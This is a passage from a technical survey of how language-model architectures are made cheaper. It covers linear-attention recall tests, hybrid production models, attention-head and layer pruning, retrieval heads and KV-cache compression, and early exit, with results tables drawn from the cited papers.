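The layer reads from memory by multiplying $S$ by a query. Suppose key A is a vector of length 1, and the text pairs it first with the value 4 and later with 7. Plain linear attention returns 4 + 7, or 11, for A. With a forget gate of 0.9, the layer returns 0.9 × 4 + 7, or 10.6, and every other stored value also shrinks by 10%. The delta rule computes what the memory currently returns for A ($S_{t-1}^\top k_t$, here 4) and, with $\beta = 1$, adds the difference between 7 and that value. The layer then returns 7, and values stored under unrelated keys do not change. Gated linear attention uses the forget gate, DeltaNet uses the delta rule, and Gated DeltaNet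 combines the two.

Lindqvist and Orvieto write that the recall gap motivated newer update rules as well as hybrids. That is plausible for the recent versions, but by their own references the delta rule for linear attention dates from 2021, two years before MQAR. In *Memory by Design*, Dowling, Jeon and colleagues (2026) describe a problem the update rules don't solve, which is that when two keys overlap, writing to one also changes what the layer returns for the other. To limit this, their layer tracks how certain each stored direction is.

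The same change can improve recall more in some architectures than in others. *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (Cao, 2026) changed how quickly different parts of the state fade. Mamba-2 then did much better on MQAR and at finding facts in texts longer than those it was trained on. In the other four architectures, the results were only competitive or somewhat improved.

### Recall in production hybrid models

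The clearest documentation of a hybrid comes from the Chinese lab Moonshot. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. Its main layer, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), is a Gated DeltaNet in which each coordinate decays at its own rate. Every fourth layer uses full attention. In the paper's comparison, the hybrid outperformed full attention throughout, needed up to 75% less memory for the KV cache and generated text up to six times as fast with a context of a million tokens.

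The Moonshot team used MQAR and called it "highly correlated with language modeling performance". KDA scored higher than Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 as sequences grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, and Mamba-2 failed the test. The team also kept full-attention layers for a reason that matches Arora and colleagues' diagnosis, namely that long-context retrieval is the main bottleneck of pure linear attention. But the number of such layers came from perplexity. The table in *Kimi Linear* compares models trained with the same computing budget:

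| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Training perplexity | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

Three KDA layers did about as well as one and took less compute to run. So the concern about recall shaped the design, but the MQAR score seems to have served mainly as support for KDA. The team doesn't describe rejecting a design because of its MQAR score.

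In July 2026, Moonshot built its next large model, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, on the same layer. The announcement from Kimi (2026) presents KDA as an efficient foundation for scaling attention and doesn't mention recall tests.

Other developers use similar layouts. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next repeats three Gated DeltaNet layers and one gated attention layer, and *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) gives the same 3:1 ratio for Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. It also lists GLM-5.3-Flash as using KDA. Nvidia's Nemotron-H mixes Mamba and attention layers. Raschka, in *Hybrid Attention*, says the few full-attention layers provide periodic access to individual stored tokens, which a fixed-size state can't offer. This is the same recall argument, but it is an outsider's interpretation of the layout. Engineers could also have arrived at a 3:1 ratio by comparing perplexities across different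 ratios, as Moonshot did.

According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), some deployed hybrids pair linear layers with sliding-window attention instead of full attention, so they can look up tokens exactly only within the window.

Researchers have also begun to study how the two kinds of layer work together. In *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, Steifer (2026) constructed a retrieval task in which the model must track a running parity (odd or even) and then fetch a matching item. A Qwen-style hybrid can solve it with a fixed number of reasoning steps. Models with only attention need more steps as the problem grows, and models with only Gated DeltaNet layers have no comparable solution. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in trained hybrids, linear attention helps build the query and softmax attention then performs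 the lookup, which resembles the two steps of the induction circuit. Developers had already adopted hybrids before this finding, so it can explain the design but didn't lead to it.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese lab MiniMax used a hybrid of linear and full attention in MiniMax-Text-01, but its later model MiniMax-M2, released in October 2025, uses full attention in every layer. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

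The first was quality. Small hybrids had matched full attention on the usual benchmarks, but a larger hybrid was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team built a proxy test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match. Sun doubted that the test would still predict real performance at an even larger scale, or that it covered every weakness. The same doubts apply to MQAR.

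The second was software. Linear attention was more sensitive to low numerical precision, and serving systems weren't ready for it. These systems have to reuse the stored state of earlier conversations and combine linear attention with speculative decoding, in which the model checks several guessed tokens at once. Sun considered these problems solvable.

MiniMax also tried to convert a full-attention model to partly sliding-window attention by training it further. The model did worse as the context got longer. Sun's team concluded that induction heads and retrieval heads, which fetch specific facts from far back in the context, had formed early in pretraining and that later training could hardly change them. Sun wrote that keeping full attention for just those heads would help, but that finding them all was nearly impossible. Interpretability research helped the engineers explain the failure,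 and their explanation gave them a reason not to use the more efficient design.

The return didn't last. By May 2026 MiniMax was preparing its M3 model with sparse attention, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*.

### How well the test predicts real performance

*Retrievit* (2026) notes that synthetic tests let researchers try architectures much faster than full pretraining does. Allen-Zhu, a researcher at Meta, argues that small comparisons on real text can be worse evidence than synthetic tests, because noise often dominates the results even for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

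MQAR still separates architectures, but their ranking depends on the details of the task. *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026) tested two-layer models on recalling 128 key-value pairs. The Transformer got 99.4% right, Mamba-2 got 48.5%, and two newer recurrent designs got 57.3% and 90.3%. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) used a variant in which the same key can have different values in different contexts. Recurrent models with a large enough state nearly solved it with one layer, while the Transformer needed two.

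A high score can also come from a shortcut. *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (You, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 130-million-parameter Mamba trained on the standard layout, with all pairs at the beginning of the text, scored 99.7% on that layout but 15.4% when the pairs were moved to the end. After training on pairs scattered through the text, it scored between 78% and 91% on all three layouts. Part of the near-perfect score evidently came from learning where the pairs usually appear.

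The most thorough test of the link to real text is Lindqvist and Orvieto's. They trained models with about 340 million parameters, identical except for the attention layer. On repeated rare pairs, the four linear models had a loss 0.12 to 0.22 higher than softmax attention, and on all other tokens the difference was at most 0.04. The gap that Arora and colleagues had found was still there, although it was smaller than the 0.66 for RWKV and Hyena. (The training texts differ, so the comparison is rough.)

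They then asked whether the fixed-size state was too small. On MQAR, the number of pairs a linear layer could recall grew in proportion to the size of its state, at about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. From this they predicted that one layer of their language models could hold around 3,600 pairs. When they trained single layers on 4,096 pairs, DeltaNet recalled 3,442 and plain linear attention recalled 3,018.

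But a language model with the same layers didn't use this capacity. Given a 2,048-token passage followed by the start of a copy, the softmax model correctly predicted 95.4% of the copied tokens, and DeltaNet predicted 56%. With 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did about as well as if it had never seen the passage. After extra training on copying, it reached 99.8%. So a model that does well on MQAR can learn recall, but ordinary training may not teach it.

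The scores were also misleading about individual designs. KDA was the best of the four linear models at extracting facts from documents and answering questions about them. But when Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to copy 4,096 random tokens, KDA was the worst of six designs, with 48.5% accuracy against 91.4% for plain linear attention, because it kept erasing information that the task still required. Anyone choosing a layer by that test would have rejected KDA, which Kimi K3 uses. This counts against the simple version of the claim by Hyena's designers that synthetic tasks rank models in the same order as real text.

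Some researchers address the recall gap by giving recurrent models more memory. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Caching*, save copies of the model's state as it processes text. This narrows the gap, though Transformers remain the most accurate on recall. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a component for copying from the context. A fully recurrent model with this component beat an ordinary hybrid on text unlike its training data and used several times less memory.

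Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the training instead of the architecture. They repeated some sentences later in the same text and gave more weight to tokens that a model predicts better with a long context. Doing this throughout the training of a KDA model raised its accuracy at extracting facts from documents to 48.9%, close to the 52.1% of an ordinary softmax model. It also made the model worse at predicting text, increasing its average perplexity on two standard text collections by 1.8.

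## Attention head analyses, head pruning and cheaper long contexts

MiniMax's engineers thought a model could save compute by keeping full attention only in its most important heads, but that finding all those heads was nearly impossible. Researchers have been ranking heads by importance since 2019, at first to delete the unimportant ones and later to save memory on long texts.

### Removing heads one at a time

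Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied the output of each head in a trained model by a mask variable, which is normally 1 and removes the head when set to 0. They tested a BERT model and an English-to-French translation model, and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100.

The translation model's encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 6 layers of 16 heads. Removing a single head significantly changed the model's BLEU score of 36.05 for only 8 of these 96 heads, and in half of those cases the score rose. Cutting a layer down to its single best head barely lowered the score for most layers, but the score fell by 13.56 points for one layer that passes information from the English sentence to the French one.

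Tests like these can overstate how many heads are dispensable. If two heads do the same job, a model can lose either one but not both. Michel and colleagues therefore also removed heads cumulatively, starting with those that had the lowest importance score

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

where $\xi_h$ is the mask of head $h$ and $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on example $x$. The score estimates how strongly the loss reacts to a small change in the mask. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads without noticeable harm, and BERT could lose 40%. Beyond that, quality dropped sharply.

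### Specialised heads and learned gates

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues traced the predictions of translation models back through the network to find which encoder heads contributed most, then examined what those heads attended to. Some almost always attended to a neighbouring word. Others linked grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. In every model, one head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

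To see whether the model needed the remaining heads, they multiplied each head by a learned gate $g_i$ and continued training with a penalty for open gates:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0)$$

During training, each gate's value is random, with a learned probability of being exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. Nearly all gates ended up either always open or always closed, so the researchers could delete the heads whose gates were closed.

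Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15 points. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, removing 44 heads lowered it by 0.25 points. The pruning removed the heads with recognisable roles last.

Voita and colleagues also put gates on all 144 heads of the English–Russian model, including those in the decoder. They then trained new models from scratch with the head layouts that remained after pruning.

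| Heads left (of 144) | BLEU, pruned from the trained model | BLEU, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | – | 29.60 |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

This model could lose far more heads than the one Michel and colleagues tested, probably in part because it kept training during pruning. Voita and colleagues saw the surviving heads take over some of the lost heads' functions. The last column shows that a model designed with fewer heads from the start learns less well, even though a trained model may not need most of its heads.

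### Why pruning heads saved little time

After Michel and colleagues deleted half of BERT's heads, the model processed 17.5% more examples per second in batches of 16 or 64, but only 2 to 3% more in batches of 1 or 4.

The larger gain is close to the most one could expect. Attention holds about a third of the model's parameters. If it also takes about a third of the running time, halving attention saves a sixth of the total time, which makes the model 20% faster at best.

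Small batches gained almost nothing, apparently because the chip had arithmetic capacity to spare. In the same measurements, the original model took about 59 milliseconds to process either one example or a batch of four.

### Sharing keys and values instead

Reading the KV cache is often the main bottleneck when a model generates text. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019), published six months after the two head studies, proposed multi-query attention to reduce this bottleneck. Each head keeps its own queries, but all heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, so with 8 heads the cache is 8 times smaller.

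On a translation model, this cut the time per generated token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, and BLEU fell only from 26.7 to 26.5. Shazeer also tried using fewer or smaller heads while keeping the parameter count equal. Those models scored between 25.8 and 26.2, which is consistent with the loss Voita and colleagues saw when training small layouts from scratch.

Grouped-query attention, which Llama-3-70B uses, has each group of query heads share one set of keys and values. It is a compromise between standard attention, where each head has its own set, and multi-query attention, where all heads share one. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) compared grouped-query and multi-query attention on T5-XXL, a large Google model, using average scores over summarisation, translation and question answering.

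| Attention | Seconds per example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Every head has its own keys and values | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| 8 groups | 0.28 | 47.1 |
| One shared set | 0.24 | 46.6 |

Ainslie and colleagues converted the existing model by averaging the key and value matrices within each group and training it for another 5% of the original steps. In a test on a smaller model, averaging all heads worked better than keeping only the first.

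Shazeer derived multi-query attention from a calculation of how much memory the chip reads per arithmetic operation, and Ainslie and colleagues built on that design. They also note that Markus Rabe had developed grouped-query attention independently. Neither paper cites Michel and colleagues or Voita and colleagues. The redundancy of heads may help explain why sharing keys and values between them reduces quality so little, but the idea of sharing them came from analysing hardware.

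### Retrieval heads

The 2019 studies used short sentences, where letting every head attend to the whole text takes little compute. For long documents, it is more useful to ask which heads need to attend to text from far back.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for such heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester inserts a sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. One needle recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. Induction heads had inspired the researchers to look for heads that copy on request. They detected them as follows:

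1. The model writes its answer one token at a time.
2. For each new token, the researchers check which earlier token each head attends to most.
3. If that token is in the needle and is the same as the new token, they count the head as having copied it.
4. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copied, averaged over about 600 tests with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens.

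A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9 on that test. Wu and colleagues called any head with an average score of at least 0.1 a retrieval head. About 3 to 6% of heads in each model met this threshold, and 45 to 73% never copied anything. Models fine-tuned from the same base model had nearly the same retrieval heads.

Masking the 50 retrieval heads with the highest scores, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50, while masking 50 random heads did much less harm. Without its retrieval heads, a model still wrote fluently but made up an answer, such as going to the beach.

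Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance on tasks other than the needle test. It lowered a Mistral model's score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1% and impaired step-by-step reasoning, in which the model has to refer back to the question. Masking hardly affected answers that the model gave directly from its own knowledge.

When an intact model hallucinated an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token. This fits the idea that attention sinks let a head switch off.

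### DuoAttention

Wu and colleagues suggested that engineers could drop most of the KV cache for heads other than retrieval heads. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that does this. Retrieval heads keep the keys and values of every token, while the other heads, called streaming heads, follow StreamingLLM's rule and keep only those of the first tokens and a recent window. Yao Fu and Guangxuan Xiao, who had led the work on StreamingLLM, worked on both Wu's paper and *DuoAttention*.

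The team didn't use the retrieval score to choose the heads, because attention patterns don't show how much the output changes when a head loses its cache. Instead, they gave each set of keys and values a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{streaming attention}$$

All gates start at 1. Training lowers them as far as possible while keeping the model's final hidden vectors close to those of the original. The training text is a long document with ten random 32-word passkeys, which the model must repeat at the end. Only the gates change, so 2,000 steps are enough. The heads with the highest gates then keep the full cache. On Mistral-7B, this method preserved passkey retrieval much better than ranking heads by their attention patterns.

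The savings follow from the size of the cache. In both models below, each key and each value has 128 numbers of 2 bytes each, so a head stores 512 bytes per token. Streaming heads keep the first 64 tokens and the most recent 256, so their cache never exceeds 320 tokens. The memory rows assume a text of 100,000 tokens.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of keys and values | 1,024 | 256 |
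| Share that keeps the full cache | 25% | 50% |
| Ordinary cache | 52.4 GB | 13.1 GB |
| Cache of the retrieval heads | 13.1 GB | 6.6 GB |
| Cache of the streaming heads | 0.13 GB | 0.02 GB |
| Largest measured cut in total memory | 2.55 times | 1.67 times |
| Largest measured speedup in generation | 2.18 times | 1.50 times |
| LongBench score, ordinary model | 37.52 | 40.08 |
| LongBench score, StreamingLLM with the same budget | 27.80 | 32.26 |
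| LongBench score, DuoAttention | 34.49 | 40.21 |

Total memory falls by a smaller factor than the cache because it also includes the weights. Llama-2-7B's total, including 14 GB of weights, falls from about 66 GB to 27 GB, a factor of 2.4. On LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, Llama-3-8B's score did not fall, but Llama-2-7B's fell by three points, more than the "minimal accuracy loss" in the paper's summary suggests.

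DuoAttention is compatible with quantization. With 8-bit weights and a 4-bit cache, Llama-3-8B could process 3.3 million tokens on a single 80 GB chip, 6.4 times as many as with an ordinary 16-bit setup.

The share of heads that must keep a full cache is 50% in Llama-3-8B and 25% in Llama-2-7B, much larger than the 5% that Wu and colleagues found to be retrieval heads. Llama-3-8B shares each set of keys and values among four query heads, so one retrieval head forces the whole group to keep its cache. But if 5% of heads were retrieval heads, scattered at random, only about 19% of the groups would contain at least one, and Llama-2-7B has no sharing. Heads evidently use distant text for more than copying it word for word.

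There is an unusually direct link between the discovery of retrieval heads and the design of DuoAttention, since some of the same people worked on both. But FastGen, by Suyu Ge and colleagues, already treated heads differently in 2023, before Wu and colleagues described retrieval heads. It assigned each head its own cache rule according to its attention pattern. DuoAttention scored higher than FastGen on a set of LongBench tasks (40.01 against 32.82 on Llama-3-8B), though the comparison had to use a community reimplementation of FastGen.

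### Which heads to keep

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Cache Me If You Can*, retested DuoAttention on harder tasks. They added up the cache memory each method used over a whole run, as a percentage of the ordinary model's, and looked for the smallest percentage at which the model kept 90% of its original score. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B. PruLong is their method for choosing heads. PyramidKV is an existing method that ranks tokens by the attention they receive and gives later layers less memory. The table uses a version of PyramidKV that they adapted to save memory while the model is still reading the prompt.

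| Method | Recalling facts | Answering from retrieved documents | Summarising | Planning trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuoAttention | 58% | 49% | 63% | 91% |
| PruLong | 46% | 37% | 59% | 93% |
| PyramidKV, adapted | 64% | under 34% | 49% | over 98% |

Methods that choose heads were best at recall, but the adapted PyramidKV was better at answering questions from documents and summarising. No method saved much on trip planning, which needs a lot of reasoning.

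The choice of which heads to convert strongly affects recall when most of them become streaming heads. With 70% of heads converted, the model's recall score fell from 95.2 to 49.2 with DuoAttention's choice but only to 91.4 with PruLong's. PruLong uses the type of gates that Voita and colleagues used to prune heads, and trains them to predict the next token in ordinary long documents. Xiao and colleagues had found that training on synthetic passkeys worked better than training on ordinary text. Bhaskar and colleagues also found that passkeys gave better recall with DuoAttention's training objective, but ordinary text gave better recall with their own, so the better kind of text depends on the objective.

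Several 2026 papers question whether one fixed list of heads can work. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that the active retrieval heads change as the model generates text, and that other heads can't replace them. A list based on averages may therefore drop a head that is rarely active but essential when it is. *PeekKV* (2026) scores the heads separately for each request, at the first content token of the answer, but the full cache has to stay in memory until then. *HeteroCache* (2026) gives more memory to heads whose attention shifts quickly, and generates text up to three times as fast as the original model with a context of 224,000 tokens.

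Other researchers measure different properties of heads. In *SGD-KV*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) rank heads by how much they help to summarise sections of a text, and cut cache memory by up to 75% with contexts of up to a million tokens. *Distance-KV* (2026) learns which distances back in the text each head needs to attend to, instead of assuming that a head has one role.

Head roles may not matter much for caching a model's own reasoning. *Random Attention* (2026) tested keeping only randomly chosen parts of that reasoning in the cache. In Qwen3-4B, only three of the eight key-value heads could preserve a usable trace of a fact on their own, which supports the idea of retrieval heads. But on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, scores differed by no more than 0.3 points between keeping different random positions in each head and keeping the same ones in all heads, with caches four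 and eight times smaller. The model restates important facts as it reasons, so the cache usually still holds another copy.

### Use in serving systems

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Key-Value Cache Compression Techniques for Large Language Model Serving*, wrote that KV cache compression was "still not prevalent" in production. They found that it gave a smaller speedup when the baseline used paging and FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention that is standard in serving software. Models with compressed caches also sometimes produced longer answers, which could cancel the time saved on each token.

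According to *RoCoKV* (2026), much of the reported gain from discarding cache entries comes from tests outside real serving software, in which scoring and deleting entries adds work. The paper's method, built into the serving program vLLM, was 1.27 times as fast as a full cache on competition mathematics and 1.43 times as fast on long synthetic texts.

Serving systems mostly save cache memory with methods that treat all heads alike. For example, *LoomKV* (2026) runs its experiments on vLLM with a cache server that moves entries to ordinary memory and solid-state drives. Its lossy baseline is vLLM's option to store keys and values in 8 bits, which halves the cache. No widely used serving system appears to give retrieval heads a separate cache by default.

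Splitting a layer's heads into two kinds also takes extra time, because the chip has to compute attention twice, once for each cache. Liu, Zhang and Song (2025), in *ZigzagAttention*, avoided this by making every head in a layer the same kind. Starting from DuoAttention's gates, they searched for the assignment of whole layers that departed least from DuoAttention's own assignment. Generation was faster than with DuoAttention, but the average LongBench score fell from 39.45 to 38.44. The ordinary model scored 39.78. The resulting model closely resembles those that developers train from the start with a mix of full-attention and sliding-window layers.

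## Layer redundancy, layer pruning, early exit and distillation

Removing a whole layer saves more than removing attention heads, because it also removes the feed-forward block. A model with a quarter fewer layers needs roughly a quarter less of almost every resource, including memory for the KV cache. In 2019, Angela Fan and colleagues published a training method that prepares transformers to have layers removed. Interpretability research has since given engineers reasons to expect that many layers contribute little, and some indication of which ones.

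### Signs of spare depth

A LessWrong writer known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. The lens applies the model's final output step to the vector $x^l$ from a middle layer:

$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(x^l)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix that turns a vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. If $p^{(l)}$ already resembles the model's final prediction, the remaining layers change the prediction little.

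Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied the lens to Llama 3.1 70B. Around the middle of the network, the decoded predictions began to approach the final prediction, and their five most likely tokens increasingly matched its top five. Each layer's contribution, relative to the size of the residual stream, dropped sharply at about the same point and grew again only in the last few layers.

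They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little and had almost no effect on later tokens. The second-half layers still mattered about as much as the others for predicting the current token. They seem to refine that prediction without producing much for other layers to use. Most of these experiments used only ten maths problems, but *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (December 2025) reports the same underuse of later layers across model sizes, kinds of training and tasks.

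Another sign is that neighbouring layers produce similar vectors. *FoldGPT* (2024) reports a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the input and output of most middle layers. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Some of this similarity is plain arithmetic, though. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, point out that most modern transformers normalize the input of each layer, so every layer adds an output of roughly constant size to a residual stream that keeps growing. Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to what is already there. After $l$ layers the stream has length $\sqrt{l}$, and the next layer leaves it with a similarity of

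$$\sqrt{\frac{l}{l+1}}$$

to its earlier self. That is 0.71 after one layer, 0.95 after ten and 0.99 after forty. The derivation by Men and colleagues covers models with random weights, which have learned nothing yet, so a high similarity can't prove that a trained layer is useless. To find that out, one has to remove the layer.

### Removing layers by similarity

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of consecutive layers. They measured similarity by the angle between two vectors, scaled so that 0 means the same direction and 0.5 means a right angle:

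$$d(x^{l}, x^{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^{l}\cdot x^{l+n}}{\|x^{l}\|\,\|x^{l+n}\|}\right)$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose how many layers to remove, say $n = 20$.
2. Run the model on ordinary text and compute the distance between the input of each layer $l$ and the input of layer $l+20$.
3. Delete the 20 layers with the smallest distance and connect the two loose ends.
4. Optionally, fine-tune the model briefly to repair the join, which the researchers call healing.

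Healing used 164 or 328 million tokens of web text and trained only small add-on matrices, so each experiment fitted on one 40 GB GPU. After healing, accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four answer options, stayed nearly flat until the share of layers removed reached a threshold, then fell to the level of guessing. The threshold was 45 to 55% for Llama-2 models (about half of the 80 layers in Llama-2-70B), 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Microsoft's Phi-2 and 20% for Alibaba's first Qwen models.

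Gromov and colleagues acknowledge an earlier interpretability finding, saying that logit lens studies "strongly suggested" that the vectors change slowly from layer to layer. They also tried deleting the deepest layers except the very last, a rule that needs no measurement of the particular model. This rule did badly without healing (retraining after pruning), but with healing it was nearly as good as the similarity rule. Once engineers know from earlier measurements where the spare layers generally are, measuring each new model adds little if they retrain it anyway.

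The choice of layer-importance score matters more when the pruned model is not retrained, as in ShortGPT. ShortGPT deletes the layers with the lowest Block Influence, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. Men and colleagues compared this score with several other rankings, including order of depth. Deleting the deepest layers first did well on MMLU but raised perplexity much more than deleting by Block Influence. A newer score, from *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), also ranked individual layers worse than Block Influence did.

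After losing about a quarter of their parameters, four Llama-2 and Baichuan2 models kept 85 to 92% of their average score on 13 benchmarks. The best competing method, which merges similar layers, kept 74 to 86%. These averages somewhat overstate how well all the methods preserve performance, because the unpruned Llama-2-7B already scored at chance on two of the benchmarks, so pruning could hardly lower its scores there. Removing 10 of the 40 layers of Llama-2-13B lowered its MMLU score from 55.0 to 54.7 in the main results, although the paper's introduction gives the pruned score as 52.2.

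Men and colleagues also pruned a Llama-2-7B whose weights were already quantized:

| Layers left | Perplexity | MMLU | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.03 | 43.2 | 1.00 |
| 28 | 10.24 | 41.6 | 1.08 |
| 24 | 22.29 | 41.7 | 1.16 |
| 23 | 40.78 | 43.4 | 1.19 |

The model in the last row has 28% fewer layers, which should make it up to 1.39 times as fast, but the measured gain was about half as large. Head pruning also saved less time than expected from its parameter counts. The middle columns are more worrying because perplexity is five times as high as before, while MMLU hasn't changed.

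Attention blocks seem easier to remove than feed-forward blocks. *What Matters in Transformers?* (2024) found that removing entire layers hurt performance, but that Llama-2-70B performed about as well with half of its attention blocks removed and all of its feed-forward blocks kept. Men and colleagues found the same pattern in the last layer of Llama-2-7B, where deleting the attention block raised perplexity from 7.60 to 7.65 and deleting the feed-forward block raised it to 12.35. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs*, suggest that some deep attention layers learn during pretraining to suppress their own contribution. They therefore rank attention blocks by how strongly the query and key matrices interact, using only the weights and no text.

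### What multiple-choice scores miss

Gromov and colleagues noticed that the loss on ordinary text grew steadily with every layer removed, even while MMLU scores stayed flat. They looked for tasks that pruning harms in the same way, and found that Llama-2-70B got worse at GSM8K (school maths problems) and HellaSwag (common-sense reasoning) as soon as they removed any layers. To check whether long answers were the problem, they had the pruned models write out their reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and those scores stayed flat too. They concluded that deep layers matter for reasoning and much less for recalling knowledge. The check is a little weak, because writing out the reasoning lowered the unpruned model's score from about 69% to 43%, which left less room for pruning to lower it further.

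ShortGPT's results suggest that text generation is the weak point instead. Removing a quarter of the layers cut Llama-2-7B's score on XSum, a news summarisation test, from 19.4 to 0.7, and Baichuan2-7B's from 20.8 to 0.04. The 13-billion-parameter models kept most of their scores. Men and colleagues guess that small errors accumulate as a model writes, and that larger models are more robust to them.

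Later work supports parts of both explanations. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed one layer at a time. Removing some layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and a coding test but left summarisation largely stable. The position of these layers varied between model families. Light pruning hurts reasoning first, and heavy pruning of small models can destroy their ability to write.

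*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested why multiple-choice scores hide the damage from pruning. It used questions that a model, before pruning, could answer both in its own words and by choosing from a list of options. After pruning, the model often failed to produce the answer but could still pick it from the list. Benchmarks like MMLU test only whether a model can pick the answer, while most users need it to produce one. The MMLU results in the early pruning papers, taken alone, therefore overstate how many layers can be removed without harm.

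### Early exit

Pruning removes a layer for every token, whereas early exit skips the remaining layers only for tokens that don't need them. The simplest rule decodes the vector after each layer into token probabilities, as the logit lens does, and stops once the most likely token's probability passes a threshold such as 0.9. If that happens after layer 12 of 32, the model skips the last 20 layers.

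Ordinary models are poorly suited to early exit because their training rewards good predictions only at the last layer. The logit lens shows that predictions in Llama 3.1 70B form only in the second half of its layers. Early exit also leaves gaps in the KV cache. If a token exits at layer 12 of a 32-layer model, it has no keys or values in the layers above, and a later token that goes through all the layers needs them.

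*LayerSkip* (2024), by researchers at Meta and several universities, addresses both problems by adding two things to training. The first is layer dropout, which randomly skips layers, later ones more often than early ones, so that the model learns to rely less on its late layers. The second is an extra loss on predictions decoded from earlier layers through the same output step that the final layer uses, which in effect trains the model to have a good logit lens.

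When the model is in use, the early layers only draft tokens, and the rest of the network checks them. This is a form of speculative decoding, which usually needs a second, smaller model to write the drafts. Suppose a model has 32 layers and drafts with the first 8:

1. The model generates four tokens using only layers 1 to 8. That takes 4 × 8 = 32 layer steps.
2. Layers 9 to 32 process all four positions at once, which takes 24 steps, and produce the full model's prediction at each.
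3. The software keeps the drafted tokens up to the first disagreement and replaces that one with the full model's choice.

If all four drafts are right, the model has produced four tokens in 56 steps, where ordinary generation would take 128. If the third is wrong, it has produced three tokens in 56 steps instead of 96. Because the upper layers eventually process every token, the cache has no gaps, and a wrong draft wastes time but doesn't lower quality. This method needs less memory than using a separate drafting model, since drafting and checking share the same weights and cache.

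The measured speedups were up to 2.16 times on news summaries, 1.82 times on code and 2.0 times on turning requests into structured commands. They require a model trained in this way.

The logit lens is difficult to credit for LayerSkip, even though the two perform the same operation, because engineers already had both of the techniques that LayerSkip combines. They had put early exits into image classifiers by 2016, and layer dropout dates from 2019, the year before the logit lens. The logit lens finding explains why early exit can work in a language model.

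### Stopping a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write long chains of steps before they answer, and they often keep checking after they have reached the right result. For these models, an early exit saves tokens instead of layers.

In 2025, researchers at New York University found that a probe can often predict from a reasoning model's hidden states whether an intermediate answer is correct. They trained the probe, a small classifier, on the hidden states at points where the model had just stated a result, using problems with known solutions. Stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high enough cut the number of generated tokens by 24% without lowering accuracy.

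This finding was applied very directly, since the probe that established it is also used to save tokens. However, the probe is still an add-on to a finished model, and it depends on labelled examples, which are plentiful for maths but scarce for open-ended questions.

### Pruning followed by distillation

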